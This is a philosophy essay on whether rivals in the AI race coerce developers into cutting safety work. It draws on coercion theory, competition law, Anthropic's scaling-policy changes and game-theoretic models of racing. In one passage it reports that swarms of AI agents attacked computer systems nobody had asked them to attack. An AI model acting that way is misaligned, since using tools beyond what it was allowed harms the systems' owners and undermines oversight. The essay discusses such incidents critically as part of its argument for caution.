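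A demand can explain why a developer sped up only if it is a demand for speed. Investors and customers are more likely than rivals to make one. *The AI Risk Spectrum* mentions the pressure on public companies to show investors progress every quarter. An investor could go further by refusing to fund a company unless it releases a model by spring. Many such proposals are only offers, because the investor does not owe the company funding. They also raise a question that Nozick asked and left open. If P coerces Q into doing something that Q can do in only two ways, does P also coerce Q into the way that Q picks? The investor demands only a release date, and the developer might choose to meet it by dropping features or by dropping safety tests.

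### Tacit and standing threats

A defender of the race complaint can rightly reply that demands often go unspoken. If a gangster visits a shop that hasn't paid him and remarks on how easily old buildings burn, the shopkeeper understands that paying will make him leave the shop alone. One can therefore look for a tacit demand by asking what the recipient could do to make the other party hold back. Nothing the pressed developer could do would make its rival hold back, because the rival will keep scaling whether the developer slows down or speeds up, and perhaps faster if it speeds up.

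Careless talk is a harder case. Executives often say that others must get on board or be left behind. Anderson holds that if someone jokingly makes a threat he could carry out and is taken seriously, he is responsible for the misunderstanding, much as we hold people responsible for being careless with a loaded gun. A dominant company might likewise be responsible if a smaller one reasonably took its boast as an ultimatum. But the smaller company would have to be able to say what it thought the boast required it to do, and "keep up with the industry" is too vague to be a demand from anyone in particular.

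The best reply appeals to standing threats. Anderson's example is a sign reading "trespassers will be shot", which makes a demand of everyone and probably isn't aimed at anyone in particular. He sees something similar in criminal law. Few people in the West smoke opium, he points out, and most of those who don't smoke it haven't weighed the penalties and decided against it. The option hardly occurs to them, partly because the state has made it so difficult for so long. He concludes that a threat can be coercive even if nobody sends a message to a particular person and few people feel any pressure. Perhaps "keep up or go under" is also a standing threat, to which every company adapts.

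The comparison fails because someone enforces the sign and the law, and no one has that role in a market. The landowner will not shoot people who stay off his land, and the state punishes people because they broke its rules. Customers leave a slow developer because they prefer another product, not to punish it for being slow, and the rival serves them because they pay. Anderson treats coercion as something an agent does intentionally, and separates his subject from theories, such as those inspired by Michel Foucault, that find coercion in the structure of society. He considers even a small parking fine coercive because the state can impose heavier and heavier penalties until the driver gives in, whereas a rival that wins customers is not enforcing anything.

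Edmundson gives an example that counts against treating a rival's growing capabilities as a standing threat in themselves, as one might treat a neighbor's pile of weapons. A "98-pound weakling" builds up his muscles until the local bully loses interest in him. The bully changes his behavior because of the weakling's strength, but Edmundson doesn't think the weakling has coerced him. Anderson agrees that this need not be coercion. He distinguishes between having enough strength to put off an attacker and using that strength, or threatening to use it, to disable someone. In one of Anderson's examples, a large man and a small woman can deal with each other as equals in nearly everything until he indicates that he is willing to use his size against her.

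Like the man's size, a powerful model could give its owner the means to make serious threats. The owner makes such a threat by showing that it will use those means against someone who refuses a demand, as a government can do with an ultimatum.

### Evidence of a hidden demand

Companies sometimes hide demands in public statements. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought such a case against Valassis, a publisher of the coupon booklets that come with Sunday newspapers. Valassis and News America had been the only two US publishers of these booklets for more than a decade, and they had fought a price war (Federal Register, 2006). According to the FTC's complaint (2006), Valassis told investors on an earnings call that it would quote News America's customers a new floor price starting August 1, 2004. It would then watch what its competitor did, and it expected "concrete evidence" in the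 market soon. If News America kept going after Valassis's customers, "then we will go back to our previous strategy", which meant resuming the price war. The FTC read this as a proposal that the two companies stop competing for each other's customers and return prices to their earlier level of $6.00 per page per thousand booklets. Valassis settled without admitting the allegations.

Valassis was nominally speaking to investors, but it was clearly making a demand. It named the company that had to act, what that company had to do, and what would happen if it didn't. It also showed that it would decide what to do next by watching the response. A launch announcement does none of these things. Whether a return to fierce competition would have wronged News America is a separate question, and the people with most to lose from the proposal were the advertisers who bought space in the booklets.

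A developer that suspects a hidden demand should first look for wording of this kind in private messages, earnings calls, interviews and contracts. For example, a company's contract to rent computing power to a competitor could let it cut off access if the competitor works with a certain partner or refuses to sell a stake. That clause would put both the demand and the consequence in writing. Anderson accepts that economic threats can amount to coercion when one supplier, or a few acting together, can cut someone off from crucial goods, but he considers such situations relatively rare.

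Timing is weaker evidence. A company that releases a model the day after its competitor does may only want to share the press coverage. The evidence would be stronger if the company eased off whenever the competitor gave way and pressed harder whenever it resisted. It also matters whether the conduct would make sense if the competitor never reacted. As Anderson explains, carrying out a threat usually leaves the person who made it worse off, while anyone who would benefit from the act anyway has a reason to do it even if the target complies. Scaling mostly benefits a company however its competitor responds, since a better model earns money and helps with further research. If a company loses money by undercutting one competitor and stops as soon as that competitor leaves a market, its conduct is much harder to explain without a demand.

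The demand on News America was to compete less, as one would expect, because companies gain when their competitors hold back. A demand for faster development would be unusual, so anyone who claims that a rival made one needs correspondingly good evidence.

Most of the ordinary complaint about the AI race fails at this step. Developers can still call the pressure coercive in a loose sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, people use the word for advertising, social expectations and the need to take part in a capitalist economy, and John Stuart Mill wrote of the "moral coercion of public opinion". But if the race coerces developers only the way an economy coerces workers, the complaint is no longer against the rival. The complaints that pass are about specific proposals, such as a demand to sell the company or drop a partner, or a promise to slow down only if others do. A developer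 that can't identify any proposal might still show that its rival's scaling breaches a duty owed to it, but its complaint would then be about that breach, not about coercion.

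## Step two: does lawful scaling wrong the rival?

Suppose a rival does make a demand, telling the pressed developer that unless it drops a planned partnership with a chipmaker, the rival will build its next model a year sooner than it intended. The faster scaling would be lawful. On Wertheimer's theory, this is coercion only if the scaling would be wrong or if, as in blackmail, it is wrong to back up the demand with a permissible act. Commercial self-interest normally justifies a business demand, so the pressed developer has to show that the scaling itself is wrong.

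It also matters who has a right to complain. In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier describes Wertheimer's condition as leaving the recipient worse off than they have a right to be "with respect to" the person making the proposal. Wertheimer's example is a lifeguard who demands a large payment before he will rescue a swimmer. A passer-by who made the same demand might behave badly, but the lifeguard has a duty to the swimmer. A developer under pressure from a rival likewise needs to identify a duty that the rival owes to it. It might claim that the rival is taking its customers, endangering the public, or breaking a promise about safety.

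### Taking the pressed developer's customers

In chapter 5 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill observed that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination benefits from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. He thought society rightly recognizes no legal or moral right of the losers to be spared this, and should step in only when the winner used fraud, treachery or force. His reason was that people in general do better if everyone can pursue their aims without being deterred by the losses this causes others.

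A case of White's helps explain how someone can suffer a real loss without being wronged. Suppose you want to sit at a bar and stay dry. I could prevent this by threatening to pour beer on your head if you sit down, or by taking the last free stool. You lose the same option either way, but you can complain only about the threat. White argues that people are entitled to a combination of things only if they are entitled to each of them, and you aren't entitled to a stool. Similarly, a developer under pressure from a rival may want to test its models slowly and keep its customers. It is entitled to test slowly but not to keep its customers, who may leave whenever they like.

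In December 1891 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took much the same view in *Mogul Steamship Co Ltd v McGregor, Gow and Co*. In 1884 a group of shipowners in the China trade had formed an association that regulated freight rates and limited the number of ships its members sent to each port. Customers who shipped only with members got a 5% rebate, and members' agents could not deal with outsiders. Mogul belonged to the association at first, but the other members excluded it in 1885, according to The Spectator's 1888 report of the trial. When Mogul sent its own ships to collect cargo, the association sent more ships and undercut it. The association also threatened to dismiss agents who dealt with Mogul and to withdraw rebates from customers who did. Mogul sued, complaining that its competitors had "bribed, coerced, and induced" shippers to avoid its vessels.

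Mogul lost in every court. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Bowen listed what traders may not do to one another, including fraud, intimidation, obstruction and the deliberate violation of someone's rights. He thought the association had done none of these things and had only fought a trade war for its own benefit. The House of Lords agreed that the association had a lawful aim in protecting its profits and had used no unlawful means.

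Lord Bramwell imagined two shopkeepers in a small town who warn a third that if he opens a shop there, they will lower their prices, and that they can afford to do so longer than he can. He didn't think the third could sue them if the warning kept him away. The shopkeepers make a demand and say what they will do if he refuses, so this case passes step one. If Bramwell was right, adding a demand to lawful competition does not make it a legal wrong.

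A developer pressed by a rival can find a better argument in Lord Esher's dissent in the Court of Appeal. He thought the association had cut its rates far below any commercially sensible level in order to interfere with Mogul's business, and had therefore violated Mogul's right to trade freely. The law has since moved in his direction, and Britain's Competition Act 1998 would now forbid such a cartel. A developer that gave away a product at a loss only to ruin a smaller company might wrong that company in the way Esher described, but one that trains a better model and sells it at a profit does not.

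A pressed developer could also object that Mill's reason for denying that losers have rights is that free competition serves the general interest, and a race that endangers everyone may not serve it. Mill could accept this, since he regarded trade as a social act that society may regulate, for example to protect workers in dangerous jobs. But a reason for society to restrict dangerous competition doesn't give the loser a right to keep its customers.

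Wertheimer's own account of rights makes it slightly easier to argue that a threat to race wrongs the rival. As Gauthier explains, Wertheimer thought that job applicants have a right against employers who demand sex in return for a job, because employers who could not make this demand would still need workers and would probably hire them on better terms. One could argue that developers have a similar right against threats to race, because they could all compete more safely without them, but this shows at best that a rule against such threats would be good. Developers have not agreed on such a rule, and its main purpose would be to protect the public, not any developer's market share.

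### Putting everyone at risk

The rival's scaling might instead be wrong because it could harm people outside the industry. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the worst harm that advanced AI might do, such as threatening humanity's survival or destabilizing the systems the world depends on. No developer has asked the world's population whether it accepts such risks.

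Mill thought that even a probability of damage to others could justify society in interfering. He treated risks that people take for themselves differently. If a man is about to cross a bridge that may be unsafe, others should warn him but let him go, because only he can judge whether crossing is worth the danger. People who choose to use an AI model are a little like this man, but a catastrophe could also kill people who have never used one and did not choose to take the risk.

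Philosophers disagree about whether imposing a risk on someone wrongs them if the harm never happens. Suppose someone puts one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping stranger and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the stranger never finds out. Most people would say that the shooter has wronged the stranger, not merely that the shooter is a bad person.

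In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), Judith Jarvis Thomson considered two principles that could explain this. The broader one gives people a right against having any risk of harm imposed on them, and the narrower one gives them a right only against high risks. David McCarthy defended the broader principle in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks* (1997). In *Imposing Risk* (2017), John Oberdiek argued that imposing a risk on people reduces their autonomy by closing off safe options, even if the risk does not materialize. A hidden trap on a path, for example, takes away the option of walking there safely, even if the walker happens to miss it. His account fits global catastrophes well, because people cannot move away from the whole world as the walker could have taken another path.

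The usual objection is that a right against risk would forbid too much. Driving to the shop for milk puts pedestrians at risk, and lighting a gas stove puts the neighbors at risk. Drivers and cooks can't ask permission from everyone they endanger. If they wrong all of those people, then most people wrong thousands of others every week.

Defenders of the right can reply that only high risks violate it. The driver then doesn't violate it, but it isn't obvious how high the risk has to be, and a limit on the risk to each person doesn't account for how many people face it. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, each person's risk would be tiny, but with eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000.

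Another reply is that the right covers every risk but is weak when the risk is small, so ordinary reasons can override it. The driver then infringes the pedestrians' rights but does nothing wrong overall. This is a reasonable view of driving, but it creates a problem for a theory of coercion. Suppose a man tells his neighbor, "Lend me your bicycle, or I'll drive to work." His driving would put the neighbor at a slight risk, so if infringing an overridden right were enough to make a proposal wrongful, he would be making a wrongful threat. To avoid this result, the proposal prong has to require a risk that the threatener cannot justify.

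Oberdiek asks whether the person who imposes a risk could justify it to each person who faces it. Drivers usually can, because nearly everyone benefits from a system that lets people drive, and the system requires licenses, working brakes and speed limits. Some benefits of AI would be widely shared too. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. But he also wrote that building AI too fast is "reckless", and he argued for slowing down partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm with similar faults and greater abilities could take over the entire internet, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

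Two months later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of disaster from AI depends heavily on the people who build it, including how carefully they train a model and whether they will hold it back if something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. If he is right, developers can't treat the danger as a natural hazard for which nobody is responsible.

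These statements don't show that all scaling wrongs the public. Amodei also argued that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, and many people think the risks are much smaller than he does. But greater total benefits aren't enough to justify scaling. Anthropic's policy aims to make sure that its models' benefits exceed their costs for the world at large, but someone who bears the risk and gets little of the benefit could still object. A narrower charge is better supported. A developer wrongs people when it goes ahead with safeguards that the available evidence shows to be inadequate, even if it is sincerely optimistic.

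### Going back on a safety commitment

A rival might also do wrong by scaling in breach of its own promises. Anthropic's February 2026 policy change is a well-documented test case, although the company that withdrew the commitment was also the one citing competitive pressure. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote earlier wording in which the company ruled out both training and releasing dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

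In the new version, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It kept its existing protections against the use of its models to make chemical and biological weapons. But it moved stronger measures, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into its recommendations for the industry, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay development only in certain situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and can't yet argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Another is when all its competitors at the frontier can make that argument and it can't.

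Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on what it had promised, and its policy always allowed exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the original version let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version, it could do so if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, but would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. Williams and Freund conclude that the commitments were all conditional in principle, and point out that the company hasn't lowered any safeguards it already had in place.

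Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that Anthropic still broke promises that people relied on. He quotes a comment in which Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, told a critic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He also quotes Oliver Habryka, another critic, who recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to a mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. According to Semafor, a board member used the same image in February to describe what the company would no longer do. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still answer for breaking its word.

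In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues, roughly, that if people deliberately assure others that they will do something, knowing that the others want this assurance, they must do it unless the others release them or there is a special justification. On that view, what the staff said in these conversations could bind the company more tightly than its written policy did. But anyone could read the policy, including the clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards, so the best complaint is that its staff gave people more assurance than the policy supported.

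Only some of the people whom the safeguards would have protected are entitled to that complaint. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a man who promises a friend that he will look after the friend's elderly mother. The mother benefits, but the man owes the duty to the friend, who can release him from it. In Anthropic's case, most of the public are in the mother's position, while the friend's position is held by the people the company assured, such as recruits, supporters, and critics who softened their objections because they trusted the policy.

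A competing developer is in neither position. Anthropic hoped that others would copy its policy, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. But encouraging competitors to copy a policy is not a promise to keep it. If two developers had agreed to keep certain safeguards, one that broke the agreement would wrong the other as a company, but a published policy is not an agreement of that kind.

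Later events make the picture less one-sided. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic held back the general release of its new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay was six weeks, though Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that he might extend it in January. Mowshowitz had promised in April to admit that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time at significant cost, and six weeks is only a modest test of that. The pause also did not restore the old commitment. It was discretionary, as the company had made clear in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

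### Acting wrongly and wronging the pressed developer

People can act wrongly without wronging the person who complains. If a restaurant poisons its customers, it wrongs them, but it doesn't wrong the restaurant next door, even if the neighbor loses business because people are afraid to eat out.

The same is true of catastrophic risk. If a rival's scaling imposes an unjustified risk of death on everyone alive, it wrongs the pressed developer's engineers, its chief executive and their children, but it wrongs them as people, just as it wrongs a farmer who has never heard of either company. The company itself can't die in a pandemic or consent to a risk to its life. It does own property, so an unjustified risk that a rogue AI system will wreck its data centers would wrong it. But that complaint is different from the usual one about losing the race.

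The law draws a similar line. In *Lonrho v Shell* (1981), Lonrho owned a pipeline that supplied oil to Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had illegally declared independence. Britain banned oil supplies to the country, and Lonrho lost its revenue by complying. It alleged that Shell and BP had broken the ban, helping the illegal government to survive and keeping the pipeline closed for longer. The House of Lords held that Lonrho could not sue them, because the purpose of the ban was to bring down the government, not to protect companies like Lonrho. A developer that obeyed a safety law might likewise be unable to sue rivals that broke it, and a rival that scales lawfully has broken no such law.

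Kiener notes that less demanding moralized theories require only that the threatened act be of a kind that would normally wrong someone, even if it doesn't in this situation. White's principle is broader still, because it also covers threats to harm a third party. If a mugger threatens to shoot a bystander unless you hand over your wallet, White thinks others could fairly criticize you if you refused without caring about the result.

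On White's view, a rival can wrong a developer by threatening to endanger the public. It might say, "Drop the partnership, or we will release our next model without safety tests." The developer would be responsible, as the mugger's victim is, for preventing a danger that the rival has a duty to prevent. The developer would have a complaint even if the release would not otherwise breach any duty the rival owed it.

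But if threatening any wrongful act is enough, the theory counts too much as coercion. Suppose a cloth manufacturer tells a competitor to leave a market, or he will open a dye works and cut his prices. The works would poison a river a hundred miles away. The competitor knows about the river but doesn't care, and leaves because he can't match the prices. If the works had been clean, he would have faced the same prices and still left, and this would have been ordinary hard competition. It is odd to say that he was coerced only because the manufacturer would also have harmed some strangers.

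A better version would require that the recipient gives in at least partly to avoid the wrongful part of the threatened act. A nightclub owner threatened with false rumors passes this test because he wants to avoid the rumors. A developer that speeds up because it fears for its revenue does not pass, even if the rival's scaling is dangerous. A developer that sincerely fears a catastrophe might pass, but then it has to explain why it responded by scaling faster.

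### If the rival's scaling is wrong, so is matching it

Suppose the pressed developer says that its rival wrongs everyone alive by imposing a risk of catastrophe on them without their consent. If it then matches the rival's pace with similar safeguards, it imposes the same kind of risk on the same people, also without their consent. So if the rival wrongs them, the pressed developer does too. Lord Bramwell made a similar objection to Mogul, which was complaining of "the very practices they wished to share in, and once did".

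The pressed developer could still have been coerced. Someone forced at gunpoint to drive a getaway car does something that would normally be wrong, and is still a victim. But the driver doesn't claim that helping robbers is all right when he does it. A developer that calls its rival's scaling wrong and its own permissible needs to identify a relevant difference between them.

It might say that its own scaling adds little to a risk that already exists. Anthropic gave this reason in the second version of its policy, saying that if another developer went ahead without safeguards, the additional risk from lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would be small. Whether that is true depends on how the risks combine. Suppose, for illustration, that each developer's scaling has an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. With four developers scaling, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1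 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%. A fifth raises it to 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The fifth developer adds about 1.8 percentage points, almost as much as the 2 points it would add if it were scaling alone.

The added risk would be small if the risks overlapped. For example, if one public model already helps people make a biological weapon, a second with the same ability may not make an attack much more likely. The argument is much weaker for the danger that a developer loses control of its model, because each new model could go wrong in its own way. The rival can also use the same argument. If each developer can excuse itself by pointing to the others, none of them wrongs anyone, and the charge against the rival fails.

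The pressed developer might say instead that the rival started the race. This would matter if the two companies were fighting only each other. But if one driver challenges another to race down a busy street, the driver who accepts also endangers pedestrians. The pedestrians have a complaint against both drivers, whoever started it.

A more promising difference is that the developer under pressure is more careful. Anthropic also argued in its policy that responsible developers who stopped would lose their ability to do safety research, which may be true. As long as its safeguards stay good, a careful developer can consistently say that its rival does wrong by scaling with poor safeguards and that its own scaling is permissible. But the typical complaint is that competition forced a company to shorten its safety tests, and a company that does so gives up the difference its defense depends on.

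According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy began with strong safeguards for future models, which the company could lower if competitors didn't have similar ones. Under the new policy, it begins with weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones only if others do or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the new rule and none had a clear lead, each could wait for the others to adopt stronger safeguards first.

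A pressed developer that accuses its rival of endangering the public therefore faces a dilemma. If scaling with the safeguards they both use is permissible, the rival does no wrong and the coercion claim fails the proposal prong. If it is impermissible, the pressed developer wrongs the same people by matching the rival, and would have to show that it was entitled to give in.

| Ground | Who is wronged | Result for the pressed developer |
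|---|---|---|
| Lost customers | Nobody, if the rival competes without fraud or force | Fails |
| Unjustified risk of catastrophe | Everyone at risk, including the pressed developer's staff as people | Fails as a claim by the company; may pass on White's looser view if the rival uses the danger to back up a demand, but matching the rival wrongs the same people |
| Withdrawn public commitment | The people whom the rival assured | Fails, unless the rival gave the pressed developer its word |
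| Broken agreement between the two developers | The pressed developer as a company | Passes, if the rival threatens the breach to back up a demand |

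## Step three: did the pressed developer have a reasonable alternative?

Suppose a developer rents most of its computing power from a larger rival. The rival wants the developer's next model for a joint product launch in April, and threatens to break the rental contract unless the model is ready by then. The developer cuts its planned safety tests from three months to one, releases the model on time and says it had no choice.

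This claim gets further than the usual complaint about the race because the rival demands speed and threatens to breach a duty that it owes to the developer as a company. That leaves Wertheimer's choice prong. Could the developer have refused without unacceptable consequences, and was the threat serious enough to entitle it to expose other people to a less tested model?

Most developers who cite pressure have received no such threat, but the same two questions apply to anyone who says hard circumstances left them no choice.

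### Pressure and entitlement

How much pressure the developer felt is a poor test of whether it had a reasonable alternative. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that a coercive threat produces a desire to avoid the penalty so strong that it moves the victim whether or not they consider giving in reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few others accept this requirement. It is also hard to apply to a company whose board compares forecasts before voting.

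Feinberg judged pressure by how much the threat frightens the person who receives it. On his account, someone with a dire fear of being patted on the back could count as coerced by a threat to pat them. A founder may likewise see losing first place as a disaster, but that doesn't entitle the company to take more risks with other people's lives than a calmer competitor may take.

Fame, wealth and love have also led people to harm others, though nobody regards them as threats. If a strong inducement were enough to justify giving in, a man who poisoned a reservoir for $10 million might have as good a justification as one who did it to save his own life.

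Wertheimer's choice prong avoids this problem because it is a moral judgment about what the recipient may do. In Kiener's example of a threatened window, you may be equally afraid of losing the window whether you are told to sign a petition or to kill someone. If only signing can be excused, the difference must lie in what you do to save the window.

A developer can't justify giving in just by showing that its loss would be greater than the expected harm to others. It also has to explain why those people should bear its losses. A rule that people may give in whenever doing so causes the least harm overall would let you injure someone to avoid being killed, but not kill someone to avoid being injured. The encyclopedia points out that we reject the same rule elsewhere, since surgeons may not take a spare kidney from one person to save another.

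### What people mean by "forced"

Ordinary speakers seem to build a moral judgment into the word "forced". Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, gave 52 people at a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, a story about a ship's captain in a storm. The ship will sink unless he makes it lighter. In one version he throws his wife's expensive cargo overboard, and in the other he throws his wife overboard. Participants rated how much they agreed that he "was forced" to do it, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). The average was 4.6 for the cargo and 1.9 for the wife.

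A second study, with 56 people, involved pressure from another person. A hospital's rules require doctors to follow the orders of the chief of surgery, who orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. In one version the doctor dislikes the patient and knows that the drug will cure her. In the other he likes the patient and knows that it will kill her. He prescribes it in both versions. Participants were more willing to say he was forced when the patient recovered (4.9) than when she died (2.9). In a third study, 60 people rated whether the doctor "did not really have the option" of refusing, and the averages were 5.5 when she recovered and 2.9 when she died.

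Phillips and Knobe suggest that people call an act forced when they think no other option was open, and that an option seems more open if it is morally right. The captain seems always to have had the option of keeping his wife on board, even if it meant drowning. *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments* extends this kind of explanation to other judgments, such as whether someone caused an outcome, by looking at which alternatives seem relevant.

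If people judge companies in the same way, they will more readily say that competition forced a company to cut its prices than that it forced a company to cut its safety tests. People who agree that the company was forced would then do so partly because they approve of what it did, and people who think the release was reckless would tend to disagree because they disapprove. The company therefore can't use that agreement as independent evidence that it lacked alternatives.

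These were small studies of fictional individuals, and none of the 168 participants judged a company. They also show how people use a word, not whether they use it well. A defender of Wertheimer can say that "no choice" has always meant "no acceptable choice", while a critic can say that moral disapproval distorts what should be a factual judgment. Even an act that people rightly call forced need not be coerced, since a storm can force someone to act but can't coerce them.

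Many people confuse having no reasonable alternative with being coerced. In a survey presented by the US medical research agency NIH, 81.6% of the surveyed members of boards that review the ethics of medical studies agreed that it is coercion if participants feel they have no reasonable alternative to joining a study because of the payment. PRIMR's *Concerns Over Coercion and Undue Influence* rejects this view because coercion involves a threat of harm, and offering money does not threaten anyone.

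### When other people bear the risk

In the April case, the rival threatens the developer, but much of the danger from the hurried release falls on strangers. Suppose that dropping two months of tests adds a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive, or 8,000 expected deaths. If keeping to the tests would have cost the company $1 billion, it saved about $125,000 for each expected death by dropping them. A threatened loss of $1 billion might entitle a company to sign an unfair contract, but it is much harder to believe that it entitles a company to impose this risk on everyone else.

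The developer could argue that the true risk is far smaller, and it may be right. Taking a smaller risk would also need less excuse, just as someone needs little excuse for signing a paper to save a window. But the developer then can't cite the great danger of AI as its reason for staying in the race, unless its own model is much safer than its rival's.

The pressed developer could also argue that waiting harms people, because AI may cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, weighs this harm against the risk from AI. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human,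 would remove both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on the weight given to future generations. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for at least a few years.

That calculation applies to a slowdown that every developer joins. If rivals are about to release similar models, one developer's two extra months of testing would barely delay any cure. So a developer can't consistently argue both that others will build the technology anyway and that the world can't wait for that developer's version.

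### The alternatives and what they cost

The developer in the April case has some ordinary alternatives. It could sue for breach of contract, look for another supplier, or deliver a model with fewer features and test it properly. It could also release the model to a few trusted customers first. Each would have drawbacks, and a court might act too slowly to help. But the rival demanded a model by April, and the developer chose to save time by cutting its tests.

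Companies under general competitive pressure have four broader alternatives.

One alternative is to slow down alone. In one version, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", a company that is ahead uses its lead to do safety work without falling behind its competitors. This needs nobody else's agreement, but a company with a three-month lead gains only three months. If it delays longer, it loses customers, and perhaps the staff and investors who wanted to work with the leader. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading developer can hold back a release by itself, though it will not be clear for some time how much the delay hurt the company.

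A developer can let independent experts test its models and publish what they find. This takes time, gives up some secrecy, and may produce embarrassing findings, but it hurts the company much less than falling far behind would. A company can do it whatever its rivals do, without waiting for a law such as the one Amodei proposed in November to put evaluators inside the leading labs. Evaluators don't slow a race by themselves, but a developer that refuses them has turned down a precaution it could have taken, which weakens its claim that it did all it could.

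**Seeking regulation.** A law that binds every company removes the competitive disadvantage of being careful. Carlsmith is more hopeful about rules within a country than about international ones, because states exist partly to solve coordination problems between private actors. Carlsmith thinks it reasonable to forbid companies to proceed with dangerous systems until a neutral third party certifies that the systems meet clear safety standards, and compares this with the rules for nuclear power and commercial flight. The 1,171 AI company employees who wrote to the US government in July 2026 were pursuing a version of this alternative. But laws take time, can be badly designed, and don't bind developers abroad. A company facing an April deadline can't rely on lobbying to meet it, but one that has complained about the race for years has had time to lobby.

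A company can leave the frontier by no longer building the most advanced models. It can then live on what it already has, or do safety research that others can use. Of the alternatives, this one requires the company to give up the most, and Carlsmith accepts that the developers who stay will still pose the risk it wanted to avoid. But he lists several reasons to leave anyway. A company might refuse to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else may do so. It might want to ease the pressure on others a little, or follow the policy it hopes everyone in its position would follow. Individuals can leave more easily than companies, as Kokotajlo did when he left OpenAI in 2024.

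A company could combine these alternatives by slowing down for as long as its lead allows, inviting evaluators in and lobbying for a law. The relevant comparison is between giving in and the best available combination, so showing that each alternative would be inadequate alone isn't enough.

Past decisions matter too. A company that raised billions of dollars by promising investors that it would always be first has made coming second much worse for itself. Someone who joins a violent gang has a weaker excuse when its leader later threatens him, and a company that chose to depend on winning is in a somewhat similar position.

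### "Others will do it anyway"

The usual reply is that none of these alternatives would make anyone safer. An essay in Time describes the fear that if a safer lab pauses, a more reckless one may end up controlling the future. On this view, the public is in at least as much danger if the pressed developer waits as if it hurries.

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) examine an argument of this form, made by an imagined company that builds a computer emulation of a human brain and mistreats it during safety training. The company says that treating the emulation well would cause delays, allowing less ethical competitors to capture the market and treat emulations worse. Bradley and Saad reply that this reasoning is "perversely self-fulfilling", because companies create the competition they fear when they all act on it, and much of the reason for it would disappear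 if they all ignored it. They add that the leading company has a special burden not to contribute to a dangerous race.

The strength of this point depends on whether developers would slow down if others did. In a prisoner's dilemma they would not, because each does better by racing whatever the others do. Carlsmith argues that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters do best by catching a stag together, but each will chase a hare if they expect the others to give up. In a stag hunt, developers would slow down if they expected the others to do so.

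Carlsmith's example has two countries, but it works equally well for companies. The chance of extinction is 50% if your side builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Carlsmith doesn't put numbers on the other outcomes, so the values here are only illustrative. Extinction counts as 0, a future shaped by your side as 1, and one shaped by your rival as 0.4. If neither side rushes, the future counts as 0.7, halfway between your side's and your rival's.

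- If your rival rushes, getting there first is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and letting the rival win is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. You should rush.
- If your rival goes slowly, rushing is still worth 0.5, but going slowly too is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. You should go slowly.

With these numbers, "they will race, so we must" is correct only if the rival will race. The result changes if you think a future shaped by your rival would be almost as bad as extinction. If you value that future at 0, going slowly together is worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and you should rush whatever the rival does. The same is true for any value below one-ninth. A pressed developer that says it would race in any case is therefore judging its rival very harshly, and it should defend that judgment openly.

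In a stag hunt, the outcome depends partly on what each side expects of the other. A developer that announces that slowing down is hopeless gives its competitors reason to believe it won't slow down. Carlsmith adds that some players may not believe in the danger at all and will race regardless, so signaling restraint to them achieves little.

There is a good objection to Bradley and Saad's point. In a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to do so, and together they ruin the bank. Their fear is self-fulfilling, but no single depositor acts unreasonably, because leaving the money in would not have saved the bank. Bradley and Saad accept that their point may not be decisive, since the ethics of technological races is difficult. But frontier developers are few and watch one another closely, so what one does can change what the rest expect. Like a bank's five largest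 depositors, they could also talk to one another. And their race can put strangers' lives at risk, which withdrawing savings does not.

### An experiment on racing

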